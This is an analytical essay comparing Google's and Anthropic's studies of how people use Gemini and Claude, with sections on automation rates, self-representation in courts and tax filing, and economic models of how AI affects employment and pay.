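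Claude and Google's AI products have quite different users. Computing and mathematical tasks accounted for about a third of conversations on Claude.ai, though those occupations make up only about 4% of US employment. In November 2025, 46% of Claude.ai conversations were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% for personal matters. Work accounted for only 13.5% of conversations in the Gemini app and AI Mode. People who choose Claude may also be more used to delegating than people who happen to type a question into Google's search engine.

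Google's automation figures cover only work conversations, while Anthropic's cover all conversations on Claude.ai, such as a student asking for a finished essay. Axios overlooked this difference when it described Anthropic's 52% as a share of "work" on the site.

Finally, Anthropic labels each conversation separately, so it can count attempts at automation that Google's single label for a whole cluster would probably hide.

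Nobody has published a study that applies both methods to the same conversations, so no one can say how much each difference contributes to the gap between 12% and 45%. The gap is therefore poor evidence that Claude's users delegate nearly four times as often as Gemini's, and a reader should check the definition behind each number before accepting it.

### Adding business use to Google's figure

A hypothetical calculation shows how much the missing business traffic could matter. Suppose that automation makes up 12% of the use that Google could see, which was mostly chat but included some free API requests, and 75% of the business API use it could not see. If business use is a share *s* of the total, the combined rate is

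12% × (1 − *s*) + 75% × *s*.

When business use is a tenth of the total, the combined rate is 18%. When it is three tenths, the rate is 31%.

However, the calculation mixes two definitions. As a rough estimate, if Google's definition scaled down Anthropic's API figure by the ratio of the two companies' main figures, the 75% would become 20% (75 × 12 ÷ 45).

| Business API use as a share of the total | Combined rate if 75% of it is automation | Combined rate if 20% of it is automation |
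|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 13% |
| 30% | 31% | 14% |
| 60% | 50% | 17% |

The right-hand column is probably too low, because a difference between chat users may not carry over to business software. Still, the table shows that the definition can matter as much as the amount of missing traffic. Automation would reach half of all use under the broad definition only if business requests made up about 60% of the total, and it could never exceed 20% under the narrow one.

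### How many tasks each company saw

Google found AI use in at least a quarter of the tasks in about 30% of occupations. Handa and colleagues had found 36% in early 2025, and Anthropic later reported 49%. It would be hasty to conclude from these figures that Claude reaches more of the economy than Gemini, or that AI's reach grew quickly during 2025.

The 49% combines several of Anthropic's reports. A task that appears in any of them stays in the total, so the figure cannot fall. Google's 30% comes from a single two-week period. Google also required at least 25 users for each task, while Anthropic's privacy rule for its January 2026 report allowed a task with 15 conversations from five accounts. Iscenko and colleagues mention the differences in sampling and their own stricter privacy rules, and warn that the figures are not entirely comparable.

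The combined figure barely changed between November 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic found that almost all the tasks in its February sample had already appeared in an earlier one. This could mean that Claude's users had stopped finding new kinds of work for it, or that most of the tasks still missing are too rare or too physical to pass the threshold. Use of Claude for the tasks already counted could still have grown considerably.

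The companies agree more closely on the share of occupations where AI is used for most tasks. Handa and colleagues found that AI was used for at least three quarters of the tasks in about 4% of occupations, and Google found 3%.

Anthropic also tried to measure how much of a worker's day Claude could do successfully. The researchers weighted each task by how long it takes, how often it comes up and how often Claude succeeds at it. Data entry workers had one of the highest scores, even though only two of their nine tasks appeared in the records. One of those two, reading documents and typing in the information, takes up most of their time. Microbiologists scored lower, even though Claude covered half of their tasks, because it didn't cover the laboratory work that fills most of their day.

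Google's researchers made no such adjustment, though for a bookkeeping clerk it would be much more useful than a count of tasks.

### What agreement between AI companies is worth

Google and Anthropic both told the public that AI mostly helps people with their jobs. Google based this on a rate of help of roughly 88%, and Anthropic on 52%. Since both companies drew the same message from such different numbers, the message depends a good deal on how a company chooses to describe its results. Anthropic could have said just as accurately that about half of conversations delegate a task to AI.

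The trade press also presented another study as support for Google's. PYMNTS's *Global Studies Show Companies Use AI for Collaboration Not Automation* paired ATLAS with a study released the same day, 23 July 2026, and commissioned by the Adecco Group, a Swiss staffing company. Adecco's study concerns employment and firms' adoption of AI. It doesn't use records of conversations, so it can't confirm what people ask AI to do. Adecco also makes its money by placing workers in jobs, which gives it a reason to welcome the conclusion. The headline fits ATLAS poorly too, because it describes how companies use AI and ATLAS leaves out the products that Google sells to companies.

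All of these AI companies have an interest in the public accepting AI at work, but their interests differ. Axios pointed out that Anthropic benefits from portraying its technology as revolutionary, which attracts users and investors. Its chief executive has warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, so a reassuring study was not an obvious message for the company. Commercial interest probably affects the wording of summaries more than the underlying percentages.

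The studies' similar methods are a bigger problem, because studies that miss the same things can agree and still all be wrong. Iscenko and colleagues describe their way of matching conversations to jobs as similar to Anthropic's. Both companies use the same American list of tasks, have their own AI models label the conversations, and hide small groups for privacy. Neither company can see what a worker did after the conversation, or any work by people who lost their jobs and stopped using AI.

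In the earlier example with invented numbers, one study that found AI mostly helps workers lowered the probability of large-scale replacement from 50% to about 45%. Three independent studies of the same strength would lower it to about 37%. But if the three studies would all miss replacement for the same reason, the second and third would add almost no evidence, and the probability would stay near 45%.

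Google found that AI use per person is about 0.9% higher where GDP per person is 1% higher. Anthropic's figure was 0.7%, though its customers are very different. Both companies also found heavy use in computing and little in physical work. Agreement is stronger evidence when the companies' differences should have produced different results, so these patterns are unlikely to come from one company's choice of labels.

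### What outside researchers can check

Outsiders can check more of Anthropic's work than Google's. Anthropic publishes summary data with its reports, including how often each task appeared and how people collaborated with Claude on it. Economists can use these data to recalculate task coverage or compare it with employment figures, but they can't check whether Claude labeled the conversations correctly because they can't read them.

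In spring 2026 Anthropic went further and let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, design their own studies, according to its own account in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. Each group analyzed roughly 250,000 conversations. Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the results for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but could not block findings because they were inconvenient. Accuracy can be interpreted fairly broadly as a ground for review, though Anthropic did not have to run the program at all.

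The researchers wrote questions for Claude to answer about every conversation and saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong categories and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, but some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

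The Stanford group's results could support a headline about AI helping workers or one about workers handing their most important decisions to AI, depending on the question asked. People were in charge of the work in nearly three quarters of conversations, and they tended to change Claude's output before using it. But in over half of conversations, they delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

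## AI use at home in place of paid services

People use AI at home for work they might otherwise have paid a professional to do, and ATLAS does not count any of this as replacing a worker. It is hard to say how much business this has taken from professionals. Far more people represent themselves in US federal courts than before ChatGPT, but American households also spent more on legal services in 2025 than expected from earlier trends.

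### Sorting private conversations

Over 86% of conversations in the Gemini app and AI Mode were private. Iscenko and colleagues sorted these using the categories of the American Time Use Survey, in which a representative sample of Americans report everything they did in one 24-hour day. The categories have three levels of detail, so cleaning a kitchen, for example, falls under household activities, then housework, then interior cleaning.

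Gemini summarized and clustered the private conversations much as it did the work ones. It then matched each cluster to one of 17 broad activities, then to one of 108 narrower ones and finally to one of 456 detailed ones. On synthetic conversations, it got the broad activity right 73% of the time, the narrower one 43% and the detailed one 24%. Some errors hardly matter. For example, someone who asks how to build a nest box with a ten-year-old rarely mentions whether the child lives with them, but the survey treats the two cases as different activities. Merging categories like these raised accuracy at the most detailed level to 32%, but the broad activities are still the most reliable.

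| Broad activity | Share of all conversations, worldwide | Share of US private conversations compared with share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Socializing, relaxing and leisure | 26.4% | About equal |
| Education | 20.7% | 5.8 times |
| Household activities | 11% | About equal |
| Personal care | 9% | |
| Consumer purchases | 5.2% | Nearly 3 times |
| Professional and personal care services | 4.8% | More than 7 times |
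| Government services and civic obligations | | Almost 20 times |
| Eating and drinking | | About one eighteenth |

The last column, which leaves out work and sleep, shows where people ask AI more questions than the time they spend on an activity would suggest. An hour with a visa application may raise six questions, while an evening of television may raise none. The high ratio for government services shows that people find official procedures confusing, or at least want help with them. It doesn't show that AI has replaced anyone, and the researchers say they don't mean the comparison as a claim about substitution.

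The ratio of almost 20 may also be too high. The time-use figures are annual averages, but Google's two weeks of conversations included the US tax deadline, and getting licenses and paying taxes, fines or fees made up the largest part of the government conversations, so the ratio would probably be lower in August. Labeling errors can also inflate the ratio for any activity that takes up little time. If an activity takes up 0.2% of people's time and Gemini wrongly assigns 1% of all other conversations to it, those errors alone would produce a ratio of about five.

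### Questions outside office hours

Just under half of the medical, legal, financial and government questions came in the evening, at night or at the weekend. Iscenko and colleagues suggest that AI lets people get help with these matters even when offices are closed.

About half of these questions came outside nine to five on weekdays, when most accountants and government offices were closed. Those hours make up 64% of the time people are awake, assuming eight hours of sleep a night, so people asked nearly twice as often per waking hour during office hours. Some of the daytime questions may be work conversations that the software mislabeled as private. Without AI, some of the people who asked outside office hours would have called an office the next morning, and others would have guessed or given up.

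### Clients who do the work themselves

Suppose an accountant prepares 200 tax returns a year, and 20 of her clients start doing their own with Gemini's help. She loses a tenth of her tax work. The study would count those clients' questions as private conversations, perhaps under household management or government services, and her own conversations with Gemini would look as collaborative as before.

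The work data can also include cases where AI replaces a paid service. A café owner who asks Gemini about a deduction instead of calling his accountant counts only as someone AI helped.

Private use is so common that even a low rate of replacement could matter. If the rough 12% rate of attempted automation at work also held in the app and AI Mode, these attempts would make up about 1.6% of all conversations there (12% of 13.5%). If, hypothetically, one private conversation in 50 replaced paid help, that would add another 1.7%.

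Many people who ask AI for legal or tax help would never have hired a professional. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models a person with a legal claim who can hire a lawyer, represent herself or drop the matter. Hiring a lawyer costs more but gives her a better chance of winning. Representing herself takes effort, mostly in writing documents, and AI reduces that effort.

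In an invented example, a lawyer charges $5,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person representing herself wins 30% of the time and would pay $1,500 to avoid the drafting. Representing herself is her best choice if her claim is worth between $5,000 and about $11,700. Below that range, her expected award is too small to justify the drafting, and above it, the lawyer's better odds justify the fee. If AI reduces the $1,500 to $750, the range widens to between $2,500 and about $14,200. People with claims worth $2,500 to $5,000, who would not have sued before, now represent themselves. Lawyers lose only the clients with claims between about $11,700 and $14,200.

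Some of the new cases may even create work for lawyers, because when someone sues a company without using a lawyer, the company will usually hire one to defend itself.

### Diane Coyle's comment

In her guest comment for Iscenko and colleagues, Coyle argues that economists need to study paid work and unpaid household work together, because people decide about both at once. Official statistics mostly measure paid work. When a new technology lets people do something at home that they used to buy, productivity can appear to fall even if everyone is better off.

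Coyle writes that "demand for market services such as therapy or tax preparation might decline" while demand for other goods and services increases. She also describes how earlier household technology had nearly the opposite effect. Washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators reduced housework, which helped more women take paid jobs, and some of those women then paid others to work in their homes.

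She thinks the potential for substitution is large. Eight categories of services that households could provide for themselves, including childcare, home healthcare and food services, grew from about 11% of US non-farm jobs in 1990 to 15.7% in 2025. But a chatbot can't look after a toddler or bathe an elderly parent, so those percentages greatly overstate how many jobs are at risk from AI conversations at home. The other services she mentions, such as coaching, interior design and filing government forms, are much easier to replace with a chatbot, but they employ few people.

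### Lawyers

US federal courts provide the clearest sign that people are using AI in place of professionals. For nearly two decades, between 9.5% and 12.1% of civil cases, not counting prisoners' petitions, involved someone without a lawyer. By fiscal 2025 the share was 16.8%, according to Zhang and colleagues, who work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI. They compared these cases with prisoners' petitions, about nine in ten of which were already filed without a lawyer. Prisoners presumably have much less access to chatbots. Relative to the prisoners' share, the share for everyone else rose by 6.6 percentage points after 2022, or 5.7 when adjusted for earlier trends.

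The increase was largest where people have to write their own complaint. In civil rights cases, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from an average of 26% before 2023 to 38% in 2025. In California's small-claims courts, where lawyers aren't allowed to appear and the complaint is a one-page form, filings did not rise. This is what one would expect if AI made drafting easier, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the timing doesn't rule out other gradual changes as the cause.

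The number of cases in which everyone had a lawyer also rose between fiscal 2022 and 2025, by 21%, from 169,308 to 205,232. Cases with a self-represented party rose by 86%, from 22,234 to 41,377. Even if all 19,143 of the additional self-represented cases would otherwise have gone to lawyers, the number of fully represented cases would have been only about 9% higher in 2025, and the actual loss of work for lawyers is probably much smaller.

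Spending doesn't point to a collapse in demand either. In 2025, price-adjusted household spending on legal services was 12.1% above its earlier trend. It was already 8.9% above trend in 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT, so AI can't explain most of the gap. Nobody knows what households would have spent without AI. Business customers' spending at law firms was also above trend in 2025, by 5.5%. There was no clear shift of lawyers from law firms to client companies through 2024.

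People who do without a lawyer also may not get the results a lawyer would. *The New Pro Se* (2026), from the Miami Law & AI Lab, examined about 2.8 million federal filings and found a similar rise in the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer, from 11.3% to 16.9%. Their win rates did not improve. Complaints with signs of AI drafting were more likely to be dismissed, and at an earlier stage. Some of these plaintiffs may have had weak cases that a lawyer would have declined, and others may hire a lawyer next time.

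Federal courts are an unusual setting, however, because most wills, leases and divorces never reach one. A person who writes a will with Gemini does not appear in these data.

### Tax preparers and tutors

Tax returns are closer to the accountant's business, and the change there was small. According to *2026 Filing season statistics* (2026) from the IRS, the US tax agency, it had received 73.9 million electronic returns from professionals by 24 April, 0.6% more than a year earlier, and 65.3 million from people who prepared their own, 1.9% more. If professionals had kept their share of electronic returns, they would have filed about 450,000 more.

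Even that small shift may not mean anyone left an accountant. The total number of returns fell slightly, and subtracting the electronic ones leaves about 3 million on paper, down from 5 million the year before. If many of the people who gave up paper had always prepared their own returns, that could explain why self-prepared electronic returns grew faster. The IRS figures also don't show who used AI or what professionals charged, so an accountant could keep a client but lose the hour of advice that used to come with the return without the figures showing it.

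The evidence on tutoring is more indirect. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of students at a liberal arts college, 85.1% of those who used AI had it explain concepts. The study suggests this could replace visits to professors' office hours, but office hours are free, so fewer visits wouldn't show that families buy less tutoring. Google found that education takes up an even larger share of conversations in poorer countries, where many families could never have afforded a tutor.

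Chatbots seem to replace some other websites. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, tracked browsing on the home computers of over 200,000 US households from 2021 to 2024. They found that ChatGPT reduced browsing most on the kinds of sites it can easily replace, such as search and news. They also cite research by Padilla and colleagues, who found that people visited educational websites less after they took up AI. A website that loses visitors may eventually employ fewer people, but neither result measures what households spend on professionals.

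### Google's estimate of what home use is worth

Iscenko and colleagues also estimated the value of the time that AI might save at home. They started with the 17.8 hours a week that the average American spends on productive household tasks, meaning tasks one could pay somebody else to do, such as cooking, shopping and childcare. They valued each hour at $12.02, a wage that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis uses for household work. If AI saves 0.5% of that time, the value per person is

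17.8 hours × 0.5% × 52 weeks × $12.02 ≈ $56 a year.

Across roughly 267 million adults, that comes to $14.9 billion.

| Assumed saving | Minutes a week | Value per adult per year | US total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | $56 | $14.9 billion |
| 2% | 21 | $223 | just under $60 billion |
| 2.8% | 30 | $313 | about $83 billion |
| 5% | 53 | $556 | about $149 billion |

The third row is not in Google's detailed calculation, but the report's summary says that saving 30 minutes a week could be worth about $100 billion. At $12.02 an hour, the value would be about $83 billion, and reaching $100 billion would require a wage of about $14.40. The authors say they didn't adjust the $12.02 for the last five years of inflation, so the summary may use a more recent wage or round up generously.

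The wage matters less than the savings rates, which are assumptions. The authors acknowledge that nobody has measured how much time AI saves across all household tasks. Blank and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76% to 176% more efficient, from which the authors derived time savings of 43% to 64%. (A task done 76% more efficiently takes 43% less time.) The authors chose far lower rates. Blank and colleagues inferred the efficiency gain from a model of how people divide their time. The households they studied spent more time on leisure and no less on productive tasks online.

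A low rate is sensible because AI can suggest a recipe but can't cook the meal. The top of Google's range still looks optimistic for 2026. Only 49% of American adults had ever used a chatbot, so an average saving of 53 minutes a week across all adults would require those users to save an average of about an hour and 50 minutes each.

Counting only time saved also misses the replacement of professionals. Suppose a couple stop paying an accountant $300 and instead spend four hours doing their tax return with Gemini. At the hourly wage Google uses, their time is worth $48, so they are $252 better off. A calculation based only on time saved would record a $48 loss for the couple and omit the accountant's $300 loss.

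## How help with tasks can raise or lower employment and pay

Even if every accountant who used Gemini in April 2026 had only wanted help, their employers might still have needed fewer accountants afterwards, because a firm can use the time saved to do the same work with fewer people. A firm can also want more accountants, at higher pay, after AI takes over some of their tasks completely. The outcome depends on how customers respond to lower prices, which tasks AI affects and how the tasks in a job depend on each other. ATLAS has little information on any of these.

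### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Many economists who study automation use the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did much to develop. In this model, either people or machines can do each task in production. According to Restrepo's *Automation* (2023), moving a task from people to machines takes work away from the people who did it, which economists call the displacement effect. It also lowers the employer's costs, and this productivity effect can create work in the tasks that people still do. For example, if software takes over data entry at an accounting firm, the clerk who typed in the invoices has less to do. But the firm can charge lower fees, which may attract new clients who want an accountant's advice.

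Technology also creates tasks that nobody did before. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18% of US workers between 2011 and 2023 had jobs introduced since 1970. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) notes that US statistical agencies did not recognize data scientists as an occupation before 2018. Autor and Thompson warn that the people who benefit from new work are usually not those who lost the old work. Few displaced factory workers, for example, became programmers. ATLAS is poorly suited to finding new tasks, because its software has to match every work conversation to a task already on O*NET's list.

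Pay can fall by more than the basic model implies. Some jobs pay more than the same workers could earn elsewhere, perhaps because of a strong union. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that automation targets the tasks in these jobs, where replacing people presumably saves employers the most. The displaced workers then lose the extra pay as well as the work.

### Lower prices and the number of jobs

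Suppose an industry employs 100 accountants who prepare tax returns, and AI halves the time they need for a fifth of their tasks. If those tasks used to fill a fifth of their time, each return now takes 10% less labour. Suppose the price of a return also falls by 10%. The number of jobs then depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly customers respond to price. When the price falls by 1%, they buy about *e*% more. Employment becomes

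100 × 0.9 × 0.9^(−*e*) = 100 × 0.9^(1−*e*).

The first 0.9 is the labour needed for each return, and 0.9^(−*e*) is the growth in the number of returns.

| Elasticity (*e*) | Returns sold, if 100 before | Accountants employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 105 | 95 |
| 1 | 111 | 100 |
| 2 | 123 | 111 |

These results don't depend on whether AI helped with the tasks or did them. Suppose AI did half of the affected tasks from start to finish and the accountants did the other half as before. Each return would still take 10% less labour and every number in the table would be the same, but ATLAS would count the original case as collaboration and this one as automation.

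The example assumes that labour is the firms' only cost, that AI is free, that wages don't change and that competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving. If firms kept the saving as profit, the price would not fall and employment would fall to 90 jobs whatever the elasticity. If wages made up only 60% of costs, the price would fall by 6% instead of 10%, and the elasticity would have to be about 1.7 to keep all 100 jobs. The example also assumes that the accountants use the time they save to prepare more returns, not to check each one more carefully.

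The table describes a whole industry. A single firm that adopts AI before its rivals can take their customers, so it may hire even while the industry shrinks.

Demand for tax returns probably doesn't change much with price, because most households need one a year whatever it costs. Demand for advice may respond more, since a café owner might call his accountant more often if she charged less. The same technology could therefore reduce accountants' employment in tax preparation and raise it in advice.

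Alex Imas, who co-wrote ATLAS, and a colleague give a more extreme example in their essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* Ten workers who each make one calculator a day become ten times as productive. If customers want no more calculators than before, the firm dismisses nine of the ten. With an elasticity of 2, the formula above implies that the firm would need 100 workers.

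A study of about 100,000 software engineers at 500 firms suggests that demand matters in practice too. According to Imas (2026), in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, Chen and Stratton found that engineers completed tasks 8.7% faster after their firms bought AI coding tools. Firms that sell software produced more of it and may have employed more people. Firms that only use software internally, such as a retailer with a website, changed neither output nor employment. A retailer has less use for extra software than a company that can sell it.

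### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Whether AI raises or lowers pay may depend on which of a job's tasks it takes over. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two occupations that lost many routine tasks to computers.

| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
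| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

After inflation, accounting clerks' pay rose 39% while their numbers fell by about a third. Inventory clerks' pay fell 13% while their numbers nearly tripled.

Autor and Thompson assume that workers must be able to do every task in their job that a machine doesn't do. They also assume that experts can do simple tasks but beginners can't do expert ones. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can take the job.

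Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic, the easier parts of an accounting clerk's job. Difficult reconciliations and problem-solving remained, so fewer people qualified for the job and those who did earned more. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over the tracking and price calculations that had required training. The clerks still had to count and stock goods, which almost anyone can do, so more people could enter the job and pay fell.

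The same pattern appeared across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, pay rose by about 18%, and employment tended to fall. Separately from expertise, occupations grew when they gained tasks and shrank when they lost them.

The two kinds of clerk illustrate the theory well but don't prove it. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because each clerk became more productive and customers didn't want enough extra work to make up for it, as in the rows of the first table where *e* is below 1. Their model excludes this explanation by assuming an elasticity above 1. The growth of online shopping also created many warehouse jobs, which probably accounts for some of the rise in the number of inventory clerks.

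In his lecture slides *LAIbor Economics*, Autor (2026) uses "automation" and "collaboration" differently from ATLAS, although he advised on the study. He uses "automation" for technology that removes the expertise from a job, even if people still do it, as ride-hailing apps did with driving. He uses "collaboration" for technology that removes the supporting tasks and leaves the expert ones, with accounting as his example. An accountant who asks AI to do all her data entry would be automating a task in ATLAS's sense but collaborating in Autor's.

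Software that takes over a worker's supporting tasks may help her and hurt someone else. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but expert work for an editorial assistant, so software that proofreads well can help the professor and hurt the assistant. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, likewise finds that keeping a job's tasks together can preserve a senior role while eliminating the less expert role that used to include the automated task. At an accounting firm, that could be the junior accountant's role.

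### Measuring expertise by the words in a task

Autor and Thompson score a task's expertise by the words in its description. They reason that specialists develop words for ideas that other people need a whole phrase to explain. "Elasticity" is rare, and a reader who sees it can guess that the subject is economics. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in writing about law, medicine and literature, so it is a weaker sign of expertise.

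Their scores use the Standard Frequency Index (SFI), which researchers calculated from 60,000 samples of text:

SFI = 10 × (log₁₀ *U* + 4).

Here *U* is the number of times a word appears per million words, adjusted downward if the word appears in only a few subjects. "Color" has an SFI of 61 and "luminance" has an SFI of 30.5, so "luminance" is roughly a thousand times rarer. A task's expertise score is 100 minus the average SFI of the words in its description, leaving out common words such as "the".

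The method misjudges some tasks. It treats "mop" as a specialist's word because the word seldom appears in books. It rates a physicist's task of devising procedures to test materials as easier than it is because the description uses ordinary words. Autor and Thompson corrected some of these errors with a list of 3,000 words that most American fourth-graders know. They still found that higher expertise scores went with lower pay among managers, whose tasks have vague descriptions such as "prepare plans".

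Iscenko and colleagues copied this method and sorted O*NET's tasks into four equal groups by the expertise they need. For each type of task in a group, they divided its share of Gemini use by its share of the task list. By this measure, use was most over-represented in the thinking tasks that need the least expertise.

Autor and Thompson's prediction depends on how expert a task is compared with the rest of the same job, while ATLAS compares it with every task in the economy. ATLAS's results therefore don't establish that AI is taking over the simple parts of people's jobs and will raise their pay. For example, checking a column of figures may be one of the simpler parts of a finance director's job but the hardest part of a clerk's. ATLAS would put both tasks in the same group if O*NET described them in the same words.

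A high ratio also doesn't mean that people use AI more for simple tasks than for expert ones. Suppose thinking tasks make up 25% of tasks and 75% of conversations in the least expert group, a ratio of 3, and 60% of tasks and 90% of conversations in the most expert group, a ratio of 1.5. The least expert group's ratio is twice as high even if the most expert group has ten times as many conversations. Vague descriptions of managers' work could also place some demanding tasks in the least expert group. Autor and Thompson expected this error to matter less for changes within an occupation over time, but ATLAS compares tasks at a single date.

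The theory concerns tasks that people no longer do, but AI that helps people with tasks can also change who is able to do a job. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, describe a race between productivity and scarcity. AI makes workers more productive, which pushes their pay up, but it also lets less expert people enter the occupation, which pushes pay down. If Gemini's explanations let a bookkeeper handle tax questions that used to need an accountant, the accountant's pay could fall even though every conversation was a request for help. In the model in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, AI that only makes workers more productive can also affect wage inequality.

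### When tasks depend on one another

The demand example assumes that saving time on one of an accountant's tasks doesn't change the value of the others. But in many jobs, one bad step can spoil the result. A tax return with perfect arithmetic is worth little if the accountant misunderstood the client's business.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) therefore multiply the qualities of the tasks instead of adding them. The title refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks. When a machine takes one over, she has more time for the rest and does them better.

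Suppose an accountant spends two hours on each of four tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours she spends on it. Her output is the product of the four qualities, 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If AI does one task as well as she did, she can spend 2.67 hours on each of the other three, and output rises to 2 × 2.67³, or about 38. Even if AI does its task only half as well as she did, output rises to about 19.

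More generally, if AI takes over *k* of *n* tasks and she used to do each at quality *q*, output rises when the quality of AI's work exceeds

*q* × ((*n* − *k*)/*n*)^((*n* − *k*)/*k*).

In the example, this threshold is 2 × (3/4)³, or about 0.84, so AI could do its task less than half as well as she did and still raise her output.

Her pay may rise too, because the tasks left to her have become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that when tasks depend on one another, measures of exposure, which add up tasks one by one, overstate how many people AI will displace. But the size of the gain in this example depends on quality rising in proportion to time. An accountant who has already checked a return carefully may gain little from another 40 minutes. If clients don't want much more work, higher output per accountant means fewer accountants.

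The benefit can disappear as AI takes over more of the job. Imas compares two firms that could each spend $10 million to automate one task. At the first, workers would still have 19 other tasks, so the firm would still need them. At the second, the task is the only one people still do, so automating it saves their entire wages. Employers therefore have the most reason to automate jobs with few tasks left, and Imas worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants. By the same logic, an accountant's pay could rise for years as AI takes over her tasks, then fall quickly when only one or two remain.

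The order of tasks also affects which ones AI takes over. Demirer, Horton and colleagues treat a job as a sequence of steps in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), and AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain. A firm may give AI a step that people do better if the step falls in the middle of a chain, presumably because handing the work to a person and back adds to the firm's costs. The researchers also found that AI was more likely to carry out a step when it carried out the neighbouring ones.

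ATLAS found that in the median occupation with any AI use, 21% of tasks had AI users, but this percentage doesn't show whether those tasks follow one another. An accountant whose AI-assisted tasks are scattered through her week still has to connect them. A firm could combine them into one automatic process if they were consecutive steps, such as reading receipts, choosing expense categories, entering the amounts and matching them to bank statements.

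### Higher pay and heavier use

Iscenko and colleagues found more Gemini use in better-paid occupations. They divided the number of US conversations matched to each occupation by the number of people employed in it. An occupation with 1% higher median earnings had 2.68% more conversations per worker. Among occupations with the same share of university graduates, the difference was 1.86%. By these estimates, an occupation that pays twice as much as another has about six times as many conversations per worker, or three to four times as many if both have the same share of graduates.

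Among occupations with the same median earnings, each additional percentage point in the share of graduates was associated with 0.76% more AI use. Earnings and education together explained about a third of the variation in use between occupations, so equally well-paid occupations often differ greatly in how much they use AI.

Median earnings were $62,252 a year when weighted by employment and $82,919 when weighted by Gemini conversations. The lower figure is an average of occupations' medians and leaves out occupations with no recorded use, although Google's summary calls it the national median. Many of those occupations probably pay badly, so including them would probably widen the gap.

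Google did not know what users earned, so errors in matching conversations to jobs could distort these results. For example, the study might count private questions about investments or contracts as the work of financial analysts or lawyers. The link with pay is too strong to dismiss for that reason, and surveys of workers show a similar pattern, but the exact percentages may be inaccurate.

Heavy use of AI by well-paid workers could mean that they are automating their own jobs or that AI is making them more valuable. Iscenko and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because they found that people mostly want help with non-routine thinking tasks. They warn that making well-paid workers more valuable could increase wage inequality. But help with tasks can also reduce the number of jobs, as the demand example shows, and their figures don't measure changes in pay.

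### Catching up or running away

In experiments, AI often helps weaker workers most, but data on everyday use show that people already ahead use it more. Iscenko and colleagues draw on work by Imas and Shukla to describe two possible futures. In the "catch-up" scenario, AI use spreads widely and the gaps between workers narrow. In the "run-away" scenario, which Imas calls "lock-in", the people and organizations already ahead use AI most and extend their lead.

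The best-known evidence that AI helps weaker workers catch up comes from a study of 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that productivity rose by 15% on average and by 30% to 35% among less experienced agents. The best agents became hardly any faster, and the quality of their work fell slightly. Other experiments, including one on writing tasks, also found larger gains for people who initially performed worse.

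The results can change when people decide what to ask. In a study of 640 small-business owners in Kenya, Otis and colleagues gave a random selection of them access to an AI adviser through WhatsApp. On average, access made no difference to their businesses, but owners who had been doing well increased their revenue by over 15%, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. The AI gave both groups similar advice, but the struggling owners asked about harder, more open-ended problems, where the advice was less useful.

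Differences in who uses AI also favour higher earners pulling further ahead. In a study of 18,000 Danish workers, Humlum and Vestergaard found that people who took up ChatGPT were already earning more before it existed. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to use it for work. A survey by the consulting firm BCG found that managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line staff. But among the Danish workers, those with more experience were slightly less likely to use ChatGPT.

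Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, adds that experiments usually give junior and senior workers the same task, while real firms give them different ones. A junior accountant might gain more than a partner when both use AI to draft the same letter, but still lose work overall because juniors tend to do more of the routine writing and analysis that AI can take over. Firms might then hire fewer juniors, which an experiment comparing two people with jobs would not show.

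The two sets of evidence can both be right because the experiments compare workers who do the same job and already have access to AI, while ATLAS compares occupations by how much they use it. The link ATLAS finds between AI use and pay fits the run-away scenario better, but data from a single fortnight can't show whether lower-paid workers are catching up.

New workers who catch up in performance also won't necessarily earn more. If AI lets a new support agent work nearly as well as an experienced one, the employer has less reason to pay extra for experience. The pay gap could then narrow because experienced agents earn less, as Autor and Thompson's theory would predict when technology removes the need for an occupation's expertise.

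Employers have some influence over who benefits from AI. In BCG's survey, 82% of employees whose leaders supported AI used it regularly, compared with 41% of other employees, but only a quarter of front-line staff said they had that support. The survey can't show that support caused the difference, since companies that encourage AI may also have more work that suits it. In the customer-support experiment, the employer built the assistant into the agents' ordinary work, so new agents didn't have to work out for themselves when to use it.

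## Total employment, layoffs and what employers report

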